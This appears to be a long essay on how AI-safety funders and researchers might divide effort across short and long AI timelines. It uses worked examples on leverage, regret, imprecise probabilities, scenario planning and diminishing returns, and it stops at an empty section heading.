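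Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more than they do. He suspects that the AI safety community has the opposite problem and may already be betting on early arrival. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but admits this is weak evidence because it is hard to know what everyone in the field is doing. Multiplier doubts that the field's current division of effort is far from what its own leverage-weighted figures imply, which was 44% for the period before 2029. Delaney suggests measuring how much effort goes to each timeline, which would help settle this.

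Even with good data, we would need a way to tell a hedge from a bet. One test is how much leverage would justify a given share of effort. Suppose a planner gives early arrival a 25% chance and divides effort in proportion to probability times leverage. Early scenarios should then get half the effort if leverage is three times as high there, and 90% only if it is 27 times as high. The largest gap in Multiplier's guesses is a factor of nine, which would be just enough to justify 90% if early arrival had a 50% chance. A division of effort that looked like a reckless bet when Ord wrote in March 2026 could therefore be reasonable for someone who accepts the November forecasts.

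In the interview, Ord accepts that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he objects to the blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He estimates that a five-year project might lose 20% to 50% of its expected value because AI could arrive first. To beat a quick project, it would then have to do 1.25 to 2 times as much good if finished in time. If neglect also makes quick work twice as valuable, the range rises to 2.5 to 4 times. Ord thinks the best slow projects can do ten or even a hundred times as much good, so they would easily meet this requirement, but an ordinary slow project would not.

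He also thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they can imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. People who choose only quick projects to avoid that regret may do less good on average.

### Greenblatt's answer

Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay, including the advice to have a broad distribution over timelines, but replied that most people should still focus on short ones. He considers early arrival likely enough to plan for. He also thinks work has more leverage if timelines are short, because it is easier to aim and most projects achieve more in riskier worlds. People may also think more clearly when they plan for something close and concrete.

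His most distinctive argument is that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. How useful it has to remain depends on the probabilities. Suppose each kind of work does 100 units of good in the scenario it is meant for, and late-focused work does only 10 if AI comes early. With a 25% chance of early arrival, late-focused work is worth

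0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 100 = 77.5

Early-focused work can match this only if it does at least 70 units of good when AI comes late. If early arrival has a 50% chance, 10 units are enough. So for someone who thinks early arrival is fairly unlikely, Greenblatt's case holds only if early-focused work also does a lot of good when AI comes late, but for someone who thinks early arrival is as likely as not, it has to do very little.

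Some work probably transfers this well. Researchers who learn to monitor today's AI gain skills they can use on later systems, and MacAskill and Taylor agree that work on short timelines builds a research community that can move to other problems. The funder's emergency plans would transfer badly because they depend on the details of today's companies. Work aimed at early AI can also do harm if AI comes late. Ord worries that people will compromise their principles to please whichever politicians and companies are powerful now, or make predictions that later discredit them. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small, although he wants people to watch for them.

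The counterargument he finds most persuasive is that perhaps much of the field's effort should go to improving the future beyond ensuring survival, and that this work may have more leverage on long timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim but is very uncertain about both. By "most people" he means at least most of the field's labour weighted by quality, so experienced researchers count for more than beginners, and many students could work on long timelines without contradicting his advice.

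### Playing to your outs

Seven of the nine considerations on Delaney's list have already come up. Neglect, predictability and the option to switch favour concentrating on early scenarios, while careers, slow work, politics and better futures favour late ones. The other two, which Delaney calls "firefighting" and "playing to your outs", both depend on how likely catastrophe is, but one favours early scenarios and the other late ones. The list leaves out Greenblatt's point about transfer and the growth of funds.

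Concentrating on early arrival appeals to people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall. Suppose advanced AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe; a 35% chance of arriving in a middle period, with a 10% risk; and a 40% chance of arriving late, with a 5% risk. The total risk is 13%, and more than half of it comes from early arrival. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction might therefore concentrate on that scenario.

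Playing to your outs appeals to people who think catastrophe is likely. The phrase comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards could still win, and play as if one of them will come. Ladish applies this to AI in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. A pessimist who thinks humanity has almost no chance if AI comes soon might work on the scenarios where it comes late, because success is still possible in those.

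An S-shaped curve can explain both arguments. Let x measure how much good safety work people have done relative to how hard the problem is. The chance of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This stays close to zero when x is very low, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%. A small increase in x raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0475 at a 5% chance. The same effort therefore achieves about five times as much at even odds. For example, a project that multiplies the odds of success by 1.1 has these effects:

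| Chance of success before | Chance afterwards | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 21.6% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 81.5% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 95.4% | 0.4 |

Two people can agree that early arrival is more dangerous and use the same curve, yet reach opposite conclusions about where effort achieves more. A pessimist might put the chance of success at 5% if AI comes early and 30% if it comes late, in which case effort achieves 4.4 times as much in the late scenario. An optimist might put the chances at 60% and 95%, in which case effort achieves about five times as much in the early one. Greenblatt's view that riskier worlds offer more leverage is therefore right only until the risk becomes very high.

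Even so, the pessimist should favour the late scenario only if it has at least an 18% chance of happening. The choice also depends on how neglected each scenario is. If the early scenario receives a quarter as much work as the late one, and each doubling of the total work improves the odds by the same factor, one more person does four times as much to improve the odds in the early scenario. That almost cancels the pessimist's reason for preferring the late one.

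Nobody has measured where we are on this curve, or shown that the real relationship has this shape. *Success without dignity* places us in the middle, where many outcomes are possible and extra effort is most valuable. Yudkowsky places us near the bottom. In the post that prompted Ladish's reply, he suggested that people try to improve the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On that scale, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. This may help pessimists stay motivated, but someone choosing between scenarios should use ordinary probabilities, because the second change raises the chance of survival by 17 times as much.

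### When convenient assumptions pile up

The idea of playing to your outs is easy to misuse. Suppose a pessimist sees no hope unless AI comes late, so she assumes that it will. Her plan also needs governments to cooperate, so she assumes that too, and then she assumes that AI will be easy to control. If each assumption has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only one in eight. To beat a rival plan that works in every world, hers has to do more than eight times as much good in the worlds where all three hold. If late arrival makes cooperation more likely, the chance may be higher than one in eight, but she still has to estimate it instead of treating her assumptions as true.

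MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, warns against assuming something is true because success depends on it. When a character named Amber hears that her company's product is almost certain to be insecure, she suggests assuming the warning is false, since she can succeed only if it is. The security expert replies that she could perhaps understand someone doing this once in a lifetime, but doing it more than once is "sheer madness". The improbable assumptions accumulate until the person is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist.

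Ladish recognises the danger and tells people not to stake everything on one unlikely scheme. If they see no way to succeed, they should look for one. He does think it is reasonable to work on one part of a plan whose other parts may well fail, provided that any successful plan would need that part. Better methods for verifying a treaty might qualify if every realistic route to safety needs an international agreement, but not if the researcher has merely assumed away the other routes.

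### Why people with the same credences should choose differently

Most of the dispute is about facts. Ord and Greenblatt disagree about how soon advanced AI is likely to come, how well work aimed at early scenarios transfers to later ones, and how much good the best slow projects do. Better forecasts could narrow the first disagreement, and records of how past projects turned out could help with the other two. Optimists and pessimists also disagree about where we are on the success curve.

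Other differences are about values. People who care almost entirely about preventing extinction have more reason to focus on early arrival than people who also care a lot about how good the future is. MacAskill and Taylor give the quality of the future more weight than Greenblatt does, though they also disagree with him about how much anyone can improve it. Someone may also reasonably want a career that won't suddenly become worthless, even if a riskier one would do more good on average.

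Even people who agree on all of this may have different opportunities. In this invented example, a researcher at an AI company, a funder and a student all think advanced AI has a 40% chance of coming early and a 60% chance of coming late. Each has one plan that helps only if AI comes early and another that helps only if it comes late.

| | Good done by early plan if AI comes early | Good done by late plan if AI comes late | Expected value of early plan | Expected value of late plan |
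|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researcher | 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Funder | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Student | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The researcher can improve safety at the company now, so the early plan is better for them. The student has little influence now but could have much more in ten years. The funder can pay for either kind of work but would struggle to spend a large sum well in a short time. Delaney and Ord give broadly similar advice. Delaney would have company staff focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups assign the same probabilities to those timelines. Ord wants people who can achieve something now to keep doing so, and people with a rare chance to build an institution to take that chance, so that the community as a whole covers every plausible arrival date for advanced AI.

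A forecast also matters more to some of the three people than to others. In the example, the researcher should switch to the late plan only if the chance of early arrival falls below 29%, and the student should switch to the early plan only if it rises above 80%. The funder should switch at 50%, so a forecast that raised the chance from 40% to 60% would change only the funder's decision. A student who could start a useful policy job immediately would have a threshold well below 80%, which is why the student in Multiplier's example did better by skipping the master's degree.

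## What can be done if the probabilities are too unreliable?

A threshold such as the 39% chance of early arrival that separates strategies A and B is useful only if the funder can tell whether the true chance is above or below it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can answer such questions reliably enough, and they explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object specifically to governments basing policy on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. But most of their reasons are also relevant to a funder choosing between emergency plans and student training.

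### Where could the numbers come from?

Most risk estimates come from counting similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age and with the same type of car. Choosing the comparison group takes judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. AI has never caused an extinction, so people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

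A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no such theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then guess how much that is. Even if they guess correctly, they learn nothing about the chance of losing control of AI.

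Without cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI at least a 12% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it less than a hundredth of that. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

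Track records can't show whom to believe about tiny risks, because scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Detecting this habit would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. By contrast, a forecaster who reports 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. Someone torn between 0.01% and 1% therefore has a reason to report the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to become forecasters or safety researchers.

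Exaggeration matters because the stakes are high. With eight billion people alive, raising the estimated chance of extinction from 0.01% to 1% raises the expected number of deaths from 800,000 to 80 million. A government that believed the higher figure could justify almost any measure, including a ban on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

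### Can a decision do without them?

A funder who refuses to state a probability still acts as if they had one. Choosing strategy B over A, for example, means acting as if early arrival has less than a 39% chance. Governments do the same. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The rule pays for itself if the risk is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that.

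A product manager at Metaculus makes this reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* and points to unstated numbers in Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, without what range being clear. Using words such as "negligible" instead of numbers makes these judgments harder to compare.

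In a comment on the AI Snake Oil newsletter, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They reply in a footnote to their essay that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That may be a good principle for governments, but it doesn't help funders, because their grants don't restrict anyone.

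Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten) defends probabilities for one-off events more generally. The best forecasters assign probabilities to events that can happen only once, such as the impeachment of a particular president, and about 17% of the events they consider 17% likely do happen. An oil company that used their numbers would do better than one that guessed. Alexander says that someone who knew nothing would have to give AI a 50% chance of destroying the world. Most people find that absurdly high, so they must know something, and a number is the clearest way to state their conclusion.

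Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about one-off events, but they think there is too little evidence about this particular one. The Metaculus employee's best example doesn't address that objection. The site's users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it happened, while published commentary was still divided. But wars have happened many times, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters do well in geopolitics.

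So the replies show that decisions need weights, but not that any published figure is a good one. The funder is in a better position than a government worried about extinction, because the choice between A and B depends mainly on dates. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI milestones if the milestones are well defined.

### Separating ignorance from chance

A single probability doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting belief and plausibility alongside it. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, on a scale from zero to one. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

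In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. At most four sides can have stars, since two are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since a third of the sides you have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to the three sides you haven't seen, and it would disappear if you saw them.

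An expert's view of AI can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Someone with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would therefore say 25%, and so would someone with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. But the first person claims to understand the problem completely and puts the Plausibility of catastrophe at 25%, while the second has almost no evidence either way and puts it at 99.7%. To tell them apart, Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

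When combining experts' views, it matters whether the weight they don't put on catastrophe represents ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, based on independent evidence. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If the rest is certainty of no catastrophe, the weight on which they agree is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

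Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts have more practice estimating probabilities than estimating Belief. The values 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 are also guesses, so a funder who distrusts an expert's 25% has little reason to trust them.

Alexander thinks probabilities don't need such additions, since people can ask how much evidence lies behind a number. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you know is biased without knowing which way. He is right that the two coins are equivalent for a single bet on the next toss, but they differ if you can learn something before betting. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. If you toss it once as a test and then bet on the side that came up, you will win 82% of the time, whereas a test toss of the fair coin leaves your chance at 50%. A measure of ignorance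 is therefore most useful to someone deciding whether to pay for research first.

### Using a range

The simplest way to admit ignorance is to replace one probability with a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Suppose the funder can say only that early arrival has a 30–50% chance. If the middle scenario stays at 35%, the two strategies have these expected values:

| Chance of early arrival | Strategy A | Strategy B |
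|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.475 | 0.660 |
| 40% | 0.565 | 0.550 |
| 50% | 0.655 | 0.440 |

Neither strategy is better across the whole range, so the range alone isn't enough to choose between them. It can still rule out other options. A project that did 0.4 points of good in every scenario would be worse than both A and B at every probability in the range. If new evidence raised the range to 40–60%, A would be better than B throughout.

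When the range of probabilities doesn't determine which strategy is better, the funder needs an extra rule, and reasonable rules give different answers. A cautious funder might compare each strategy's lowest value, which favours A by 0.475 to 0.44. An optimist might compare the highest values, which favours B by 0.66 to 0.655. Using the midpoint of the range, 40%, favours A. Treating 30% as Belief and 50% as Plausibility gives 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50) = 37.5%, which favours B, although Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always limits on a probability. Some people conclude that either choice is acceptable and that the funder may decide on other grounds, such as which team seems more competent.

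The ends of the range can also matter as much as a single number would. If the funder lowered the bottom from 30% to 25%, A's lowest value would fall to 0.43 and the cautious rule would switch to B. Few people could explain why their range starts at 30% rather than 25%. Using the widest possible range, 0–100%, doesn't solve the problem, because evidence could never narrow it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, leaves credences of 0% and 100% unchanged.

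### Minimising regret

A funder can also choose a strategy without probabilities, using a method called minimax regret. A strategy's regret in a scenario is how much less it achieves there than the best available strategy would have. The funder finds each strategy's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the strategy for which it is smallest.

| Regret | Early | Middle | Late | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
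| Strategy A | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Strategy B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Half the money to each | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If AI arrives late, A achieves 0.1 and B would have achieved 1.2, so the regret for A is 1.1. B's worst regret is 0.9, so B is the better single choice, but an even split does much better than either. The split's advantage assumes linear returns, meaning that half the money does half the good. If the team writing emergency plans could do nothing with half a grant, the split would achieve only 0.05 points under early arrival. Its worst regret would then be 0.95, slightly higher than B's.

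The method ignores how likely each scenario is. If early arrival had only a 1% chance, the funder would still split the money, giving up 0.38 points of expected value compared with choosing B. The ranking can also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose a third project would do 1.5 points of good if AI came early and none otherwise. The worst regret for B would rise to 1.4, while A's would stay at 1.1 and the new project's would be 1.2. The funder would then switch from preferring B to preferring A.

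A compromise is to calculate regret from expected values, using only probabilities from 30% to 50%. The largest regret for A is then 0.185, at 30%, and the largest for B is 0.215, at 50%. This favours A, whereas calculating regret without probabilities favoured B, so even a vague forecast can change the answer.

### Testing strategies against scenarios

Scenario planning starts from the same table of strategies and futures, but its users often fill it in with descriptions instead of numbers. O'Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond* sets out two contrasting futures, one in which AI transforms the economy beyond recognition and one in which it spreads like earlier technologies, and looks for strategies that could survive either. Convergence Analysis describes a more systematic approach, which roughly follows these steps:

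1. Choose a few uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy is best.
2. Give each feature several possible values and combine them into scenarios. For example, AGI in five years, AGI in 20 years or business as usual, combined with easy, moderate or very difficult alignment, makes nine scenarios.
3. Discard combinations that make no sense, and describe the others in enough detail to reason about them.
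4. Ask how each strategy would perform in each scenario, either against a particular danger or as part of a particular route to a good outcome.
5. Look for a strategy that does acceptably well in all of them, or change the existing strategies until one does.

Robust decision making adds a computer model, so planners can test far more combinations of assumptions. They begin with a strategy, search for the assumptions under which it fails, improve it and test it again. They wait until the end, when they know which assumptions matter, to ask how likely those assumptions are.

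Suppose the funder wants at least 0.3 points of good in every scenario. Strategy A fails if AI arrives late, and B fails if it arrives early, because each then does only 0.1 points of good. An even split passes, with 0.55, 0.5 and 0.65 points in the three scenarios. The funder then checks how far the leverage estimates can fall before the split fails. It fails under early arrival if A's leverage there is below 0.5, rather than the estimated 1.0, and under late arrival if B's leverage there is below 0.5, rather than the estimated 1.2.

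The funder can ask people at AI companies whether emergency plans would do at least half as much good as expected, which is easier to answer than when AI will arrive. If they are doubtful, the funder could move to a 60:40 split. This would pass the early test as long as A's leverage under early arrival was at least 0.43, but B's leverage under late arrival would then have to be at least 0.6. A real analysis would vary many more assumptions at once, but it would also produce a list of the conditions under which each strategy fails.

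### RAND's advice on preparing too much or too little

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of AGI to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of arguing about exact probabilities. In their view, these should be scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with, especially those that nobody has prepared for. Military planners already do this. They prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely, because it would be so damaging.

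The same RAND report sorts policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Some are useful whenever it comes, such as hiring technical experts into government, building the ability to test AI systems, tracking trends and creating forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on certain timelines, such as imposing strict safety requirements soon if AGI is close, or waiting to see how jobs change if it isn't. Both of the funder's grants are in the second group. A project in the first group might do 0.5 points of good in every scenario. Its worst regret would be 0.7, lower than A's or B's, but its expected value would be below that of the better grant at every probability of early arrival. The gap would be between 0.06 and 0.16 points if early arrival has a 30–50% chance.

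Sarma and colleagues also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. They should fund research continuously, whatever timelines they expect, because stopping and starting wastes money. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects are visible, but the laws and programmes that deliver it take years to set up.

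Many people argue that governments should assume AGI is near because preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. If AGI came in the early 2030s and nobody was ready, the damage could be severe and obvious. If it came in 2050, the government would merely have trained experts and built testing facilities early. Sarma and colleagues weigh several drawbacks against this. Money spent on unlikely dangers can't be spent on present ones. Large companies can comply with rules more easily than small ones, and rules can also hold back AI that people would use for defence. Precautions may also deter people from attempting inventions, and nobody can measure that loss. Taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any precaution.

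The argument only lowers the probability of early AGI needed to justify preparing. If failing to prepare would be ten times as bad as preparing needlessly, preparation is worthwhile when AGI has more than a one-in-eleven chance of coming early. If it would be a hundred times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. For someone who thinks the chance is even lower, waiting is better.

### A choice that survives disagreement about risk

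Sometimes people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A regulator who wants more safety research could take computing power from customers, which would worsen their service but not delay AI progress. Or the regulator could take it from capability research, which would slow AI progress, giving safety researchers more time but making customers wait longer for better AI.

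The regulator accepts two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during takeoff (about two months' worth), and no advance in capability may come more than 12 months late. In Gan's main calculation, the best approach is to take computing power from customers and use it for safety research early in takeoff. Safety research begins with more than a third of all computing power, and its share returns to 5% once AI has made half of takeoff's capability gains, about 15 months into an 18-month takeoff. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% by a pessimistic regulator's estimate, and from 25% to 14% by a more hopeful one's. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research.

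The agreement follows from how Gan represents danger. If H is the total hazard over takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e⁻ᴴ

A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39, and a 25% chance to 0.29. Gan assumes that safety research reduces all later hazard by the same proportion, however large that hazard is. The rule cuts H to about 51% of its original size in both cases, to 0.71 and 0.15, which correspond to chances of 51% and 14%. Two regulators who disagree about the size of the hazard should therefore divide the computing power in the same way, though disagreement about how well safety research works could lead them to divide it differently.

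Gan takes the main inputs from an example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The danger ends once AI surpasses top human experts, and customers can then use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs. The model has only one company, with no interests of its own, and the regulator can tell safety research from other research. The model represents a rival only through the 12-month limit.

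Some more mundane disagreements would change the answer, such as one over how much computing power goes to capability research. If the share is more than 64%, the regulator should take the computing power for extra safety research from there instead. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that the extra safety research should come from slowing capability work. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

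Gan also uses minimax regret to choose among rules that keep the shares constant, across 13 possibilities for how safety research works. In the ten where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the chosen rule is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best rule on the same list. When safety research does make AI more capable, the worst regret reaches 5.9 points in the main case. If the danger continues after takeoff, the same rule has low regret only because the alternatives are almost as bad, and it still leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe.

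The regulators also use their credences again when they decide how much service customers should give up, a limit that Gan sets in advance. Someone who thinks the risk is 75% would gladly give up two months of service to reduce it by 24 points, but someone who thinks it is 5% might refuse, because the same two months would reduce it by only 2.4 points.

### Who decides what is plausible?

All these methods need a list of scenarios, and the list can determine the answer. If the funder in the regret example considers early arrival too unlikely to include, B is better in both remaining scenarios and should get all the money. If the funder instead leaves out late arrival, A's worst regret falls to 0.2 while B's stays at 0.9, so A is the better single choice.

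Planners can't avoid judging which scenarios are likely by including all of them, since there is always a stranger one to add. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. As with AI scenarios, no past cases or tested theory give the probability of an alien invasion, yet everyone treats it as tiny. Convergence Analysis accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will have to judge which scenarios are more likely. The academic study that began with 15 million scenarios used expert forecasts to reduce them to four, although scenario planning was supposed to make forecasts less important.

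Narayanan and Kapoor face the same difficulty in *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that sets out their alternative. They recommend policies that make society more resilient, so that it can absorb shocks and limit the damage. Most of these should help however AI develops, including protecting the free press and whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and developing early warning systems. They also recommend policies such as increasing competition and releasing AI models openly, which would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously for now and be ready to change course. This advice makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely enough in the near future, particularly since nobody can recall a model once people have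 downloaded it.

Disagreements about probabilities matter less for policies that help in every scenario. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) finds substantial agreement between the two camps on near-term policy, despite their very different expectations about superintelligence. A government can adopt the shared policies without deciding which camp is right. A funder with a limited budget still has to decide how to divide it between those policies and projects that would help in only one scenario.

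For that decision, the funder doesn't need an exact probability. It may be enough to judge whether a scenario is likely enough to include, and the funder can state the cut-off openly. Suppose two funders give early arrival a 10% chance and both minimise regret. One who includes every scenario above 5% would divide the money between A and B, while one who includes only those above 20% would give it all to B. Since they agree about the forecast and the method, they can see that they disagree about the cut-off.

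## When should effort be spread across scenarios, and when should it move?

How the funder should divide the budget among the chosen scenarios depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar falls as spending on a scenario rises. Suppose one scenario has an 80% chance of happening and another has a 20% chance, and the same sum would do equal good in whichever one happens.

| Returns | Effect of more money | Likely scenario | Unlikely scenario |
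|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Twice the money does twice the good | 100% | 0% |
| Square root | Four times the money does twice the good | 94% | 6% |
| Logarithmic | Each doubling adds the same amount of good | 80% | 20% |
| Steeper still | Each doubling halves the remaining problem | 67% | 33% |

To find these shares, the funder moves money between the scenarios until the last dollar has the same expected value in both. With constant returns that never happens, because a dollar is always worth four times as much in the likely scenario. With square-root returns, if x is the likely scenario's share, the two values are equal when

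0.8 / (2√x) = 0.2 / (2√(1 − x))

So √x must be four times √(1 − x), which makes x 16 times 1 − x. With logarithmic returns, the condition is 0.8/x = 0.2/(1 − x), so x = 0.8.

Dividing effort in proportion to probability is therefore right only if returns diminish at one particular rate. The earlier test for telling a hedge from a bet was based on that rate. This is why leverage had to be 27 times as high to justify giving 90% of the effort to a scenario with a 25% chance. With square-root returns, nine times is enough. A critic who calls a lopsided division reckless therefore needs a view about how quickly returns diminish, as well as about dates.

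A funder can get a rough idea of the returns curve by asking applicants what they would do with four times the money. But smooth curves leave out minimum project sizes. A funder with $1 million who assumes logarithmic returns would give $10,000 to a scenario with a 1% chance, which won't pay for a team. The funder should either drop that scenario or find others to share the cost.

### One person and a whole field

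A researcher who spends four days a week on emergency plans for 2027 and one on a treaty for the 2040s will probably do both badly, because expertise takes time to build. A field of 1,000 people can avoid this problem by having 800 specialise in one scenario and 200 in the other, and the 200 don't need to believe their scenario is likely.

The best choice for one person depends on what others are already doing. Suppose returns are logarithmic, and 900 people work on a scenario with an 80% chance while 100 work on the other, which has a 20% chance. The expected benefit of one more person is 0.8/900 ≈ 0.0009 in the first group and 0.2/100 = 0.002 in the second, so a newcomer does more than twice as much good by preparing for the less likely scenario. The same applies to a small donor. A funder large enough to double the field's budget should instead aim for an 80/20 split overall, which here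 means giving 70% of the new money to the likely scenario and 30% to the unlikely one.

Too many people can switch scenarios in response to news if they don't consider what others will do. If the chance of early arrival rises from 40% to 60%, 200 of the 1,000 people should move if returns are logarithmic, but all 1,000 will move if everyone works on whichever scenario they think more likely. The best people to move are those who have just started a project or whose skills transfer easily, but they can identify themselves only if people are open about what they are working on and what would make them change.

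The evidence on how the field divides its effort is mostly impressions. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says that people trying to reduce existential risk overemphasize plans that help if AGI comes in less than ten years. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are not doing anything likely to produce benefits within six to twelve months. Both could be right if much of the work is aimed at a period two to nine years away. But neither gives a headcount, and each is arguing for the kind of work they think people neglect. The measurement Delaney suggested would help, although anyone doing it would have to decide how to count work that is useful in several scenarios.

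### Is a better forecast worth paying for?

Research on a forecast is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the funder does. In the earlier example, strategy A scores 0.565 and strategy B 0.550 when early arrival has a 40% chance. Suppose a study would move that chance to either 30% or 50%, with equal probability, and leave the middle scenario at 35%. The funder would choose B at 30%, where it scores 0.660, and A at 50%, where it scores 0.655.

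With the study, the funder expects (0.660 + 0.655)/2 = 0.6575 points of good. Without it, they would choose A and expect 0.565. The study adds 0.0925 points, so if returns are constant, the funder could spend up to 14% of the budget on it and still come out ahead. A funder who started at 55% and expected the study to move that estimate to 50% or 60% would choose A either way, so they shouldn't pay for the study.

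Waiting for the result could also erase the gain. This would happen if the study took six months and the delay reduced strategy A's value by 28%. Emergency plans for 2027 could easily lose that much value.

Macroscopic Ventures, a funder, commissioned the Swift Centre forecasts of deliberate pacing. Oscar advises against deferring to them entirely, but thinks they should be an important input because generalist forecasters are usually strong on near-term questions. Suppose the funder in our example had ignored pacing and given early arrival a 40% probability. If there is a 19% chance of a delay long enough to move early arrival into the middle period, the probabilities of early, middle and late arrival become about 32%, 43% and 25%. Strategy A then scores 0.52 and B scores 0.59, so the funder should switch to B. The same forecast wouldn't change the plans of the company researcher in the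 earlier example, who would switch only if the probability of early arrival fell below 29%.

A funder who divides a budget between two scenarios will adjust the division slightly after almost any news, but the adjustment may be worth very little. With square-root returns, the best division is 94:6 if one scenario has an 80% chance and roughly 84:16 if it has a 70% chance. A funder who kept the 94:6 division after the chance fell from 80% to 70% would lose only 1.3% of the achievable good. If the chance fell to 50%, the funder would lose 14%.

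### The cost of changing course

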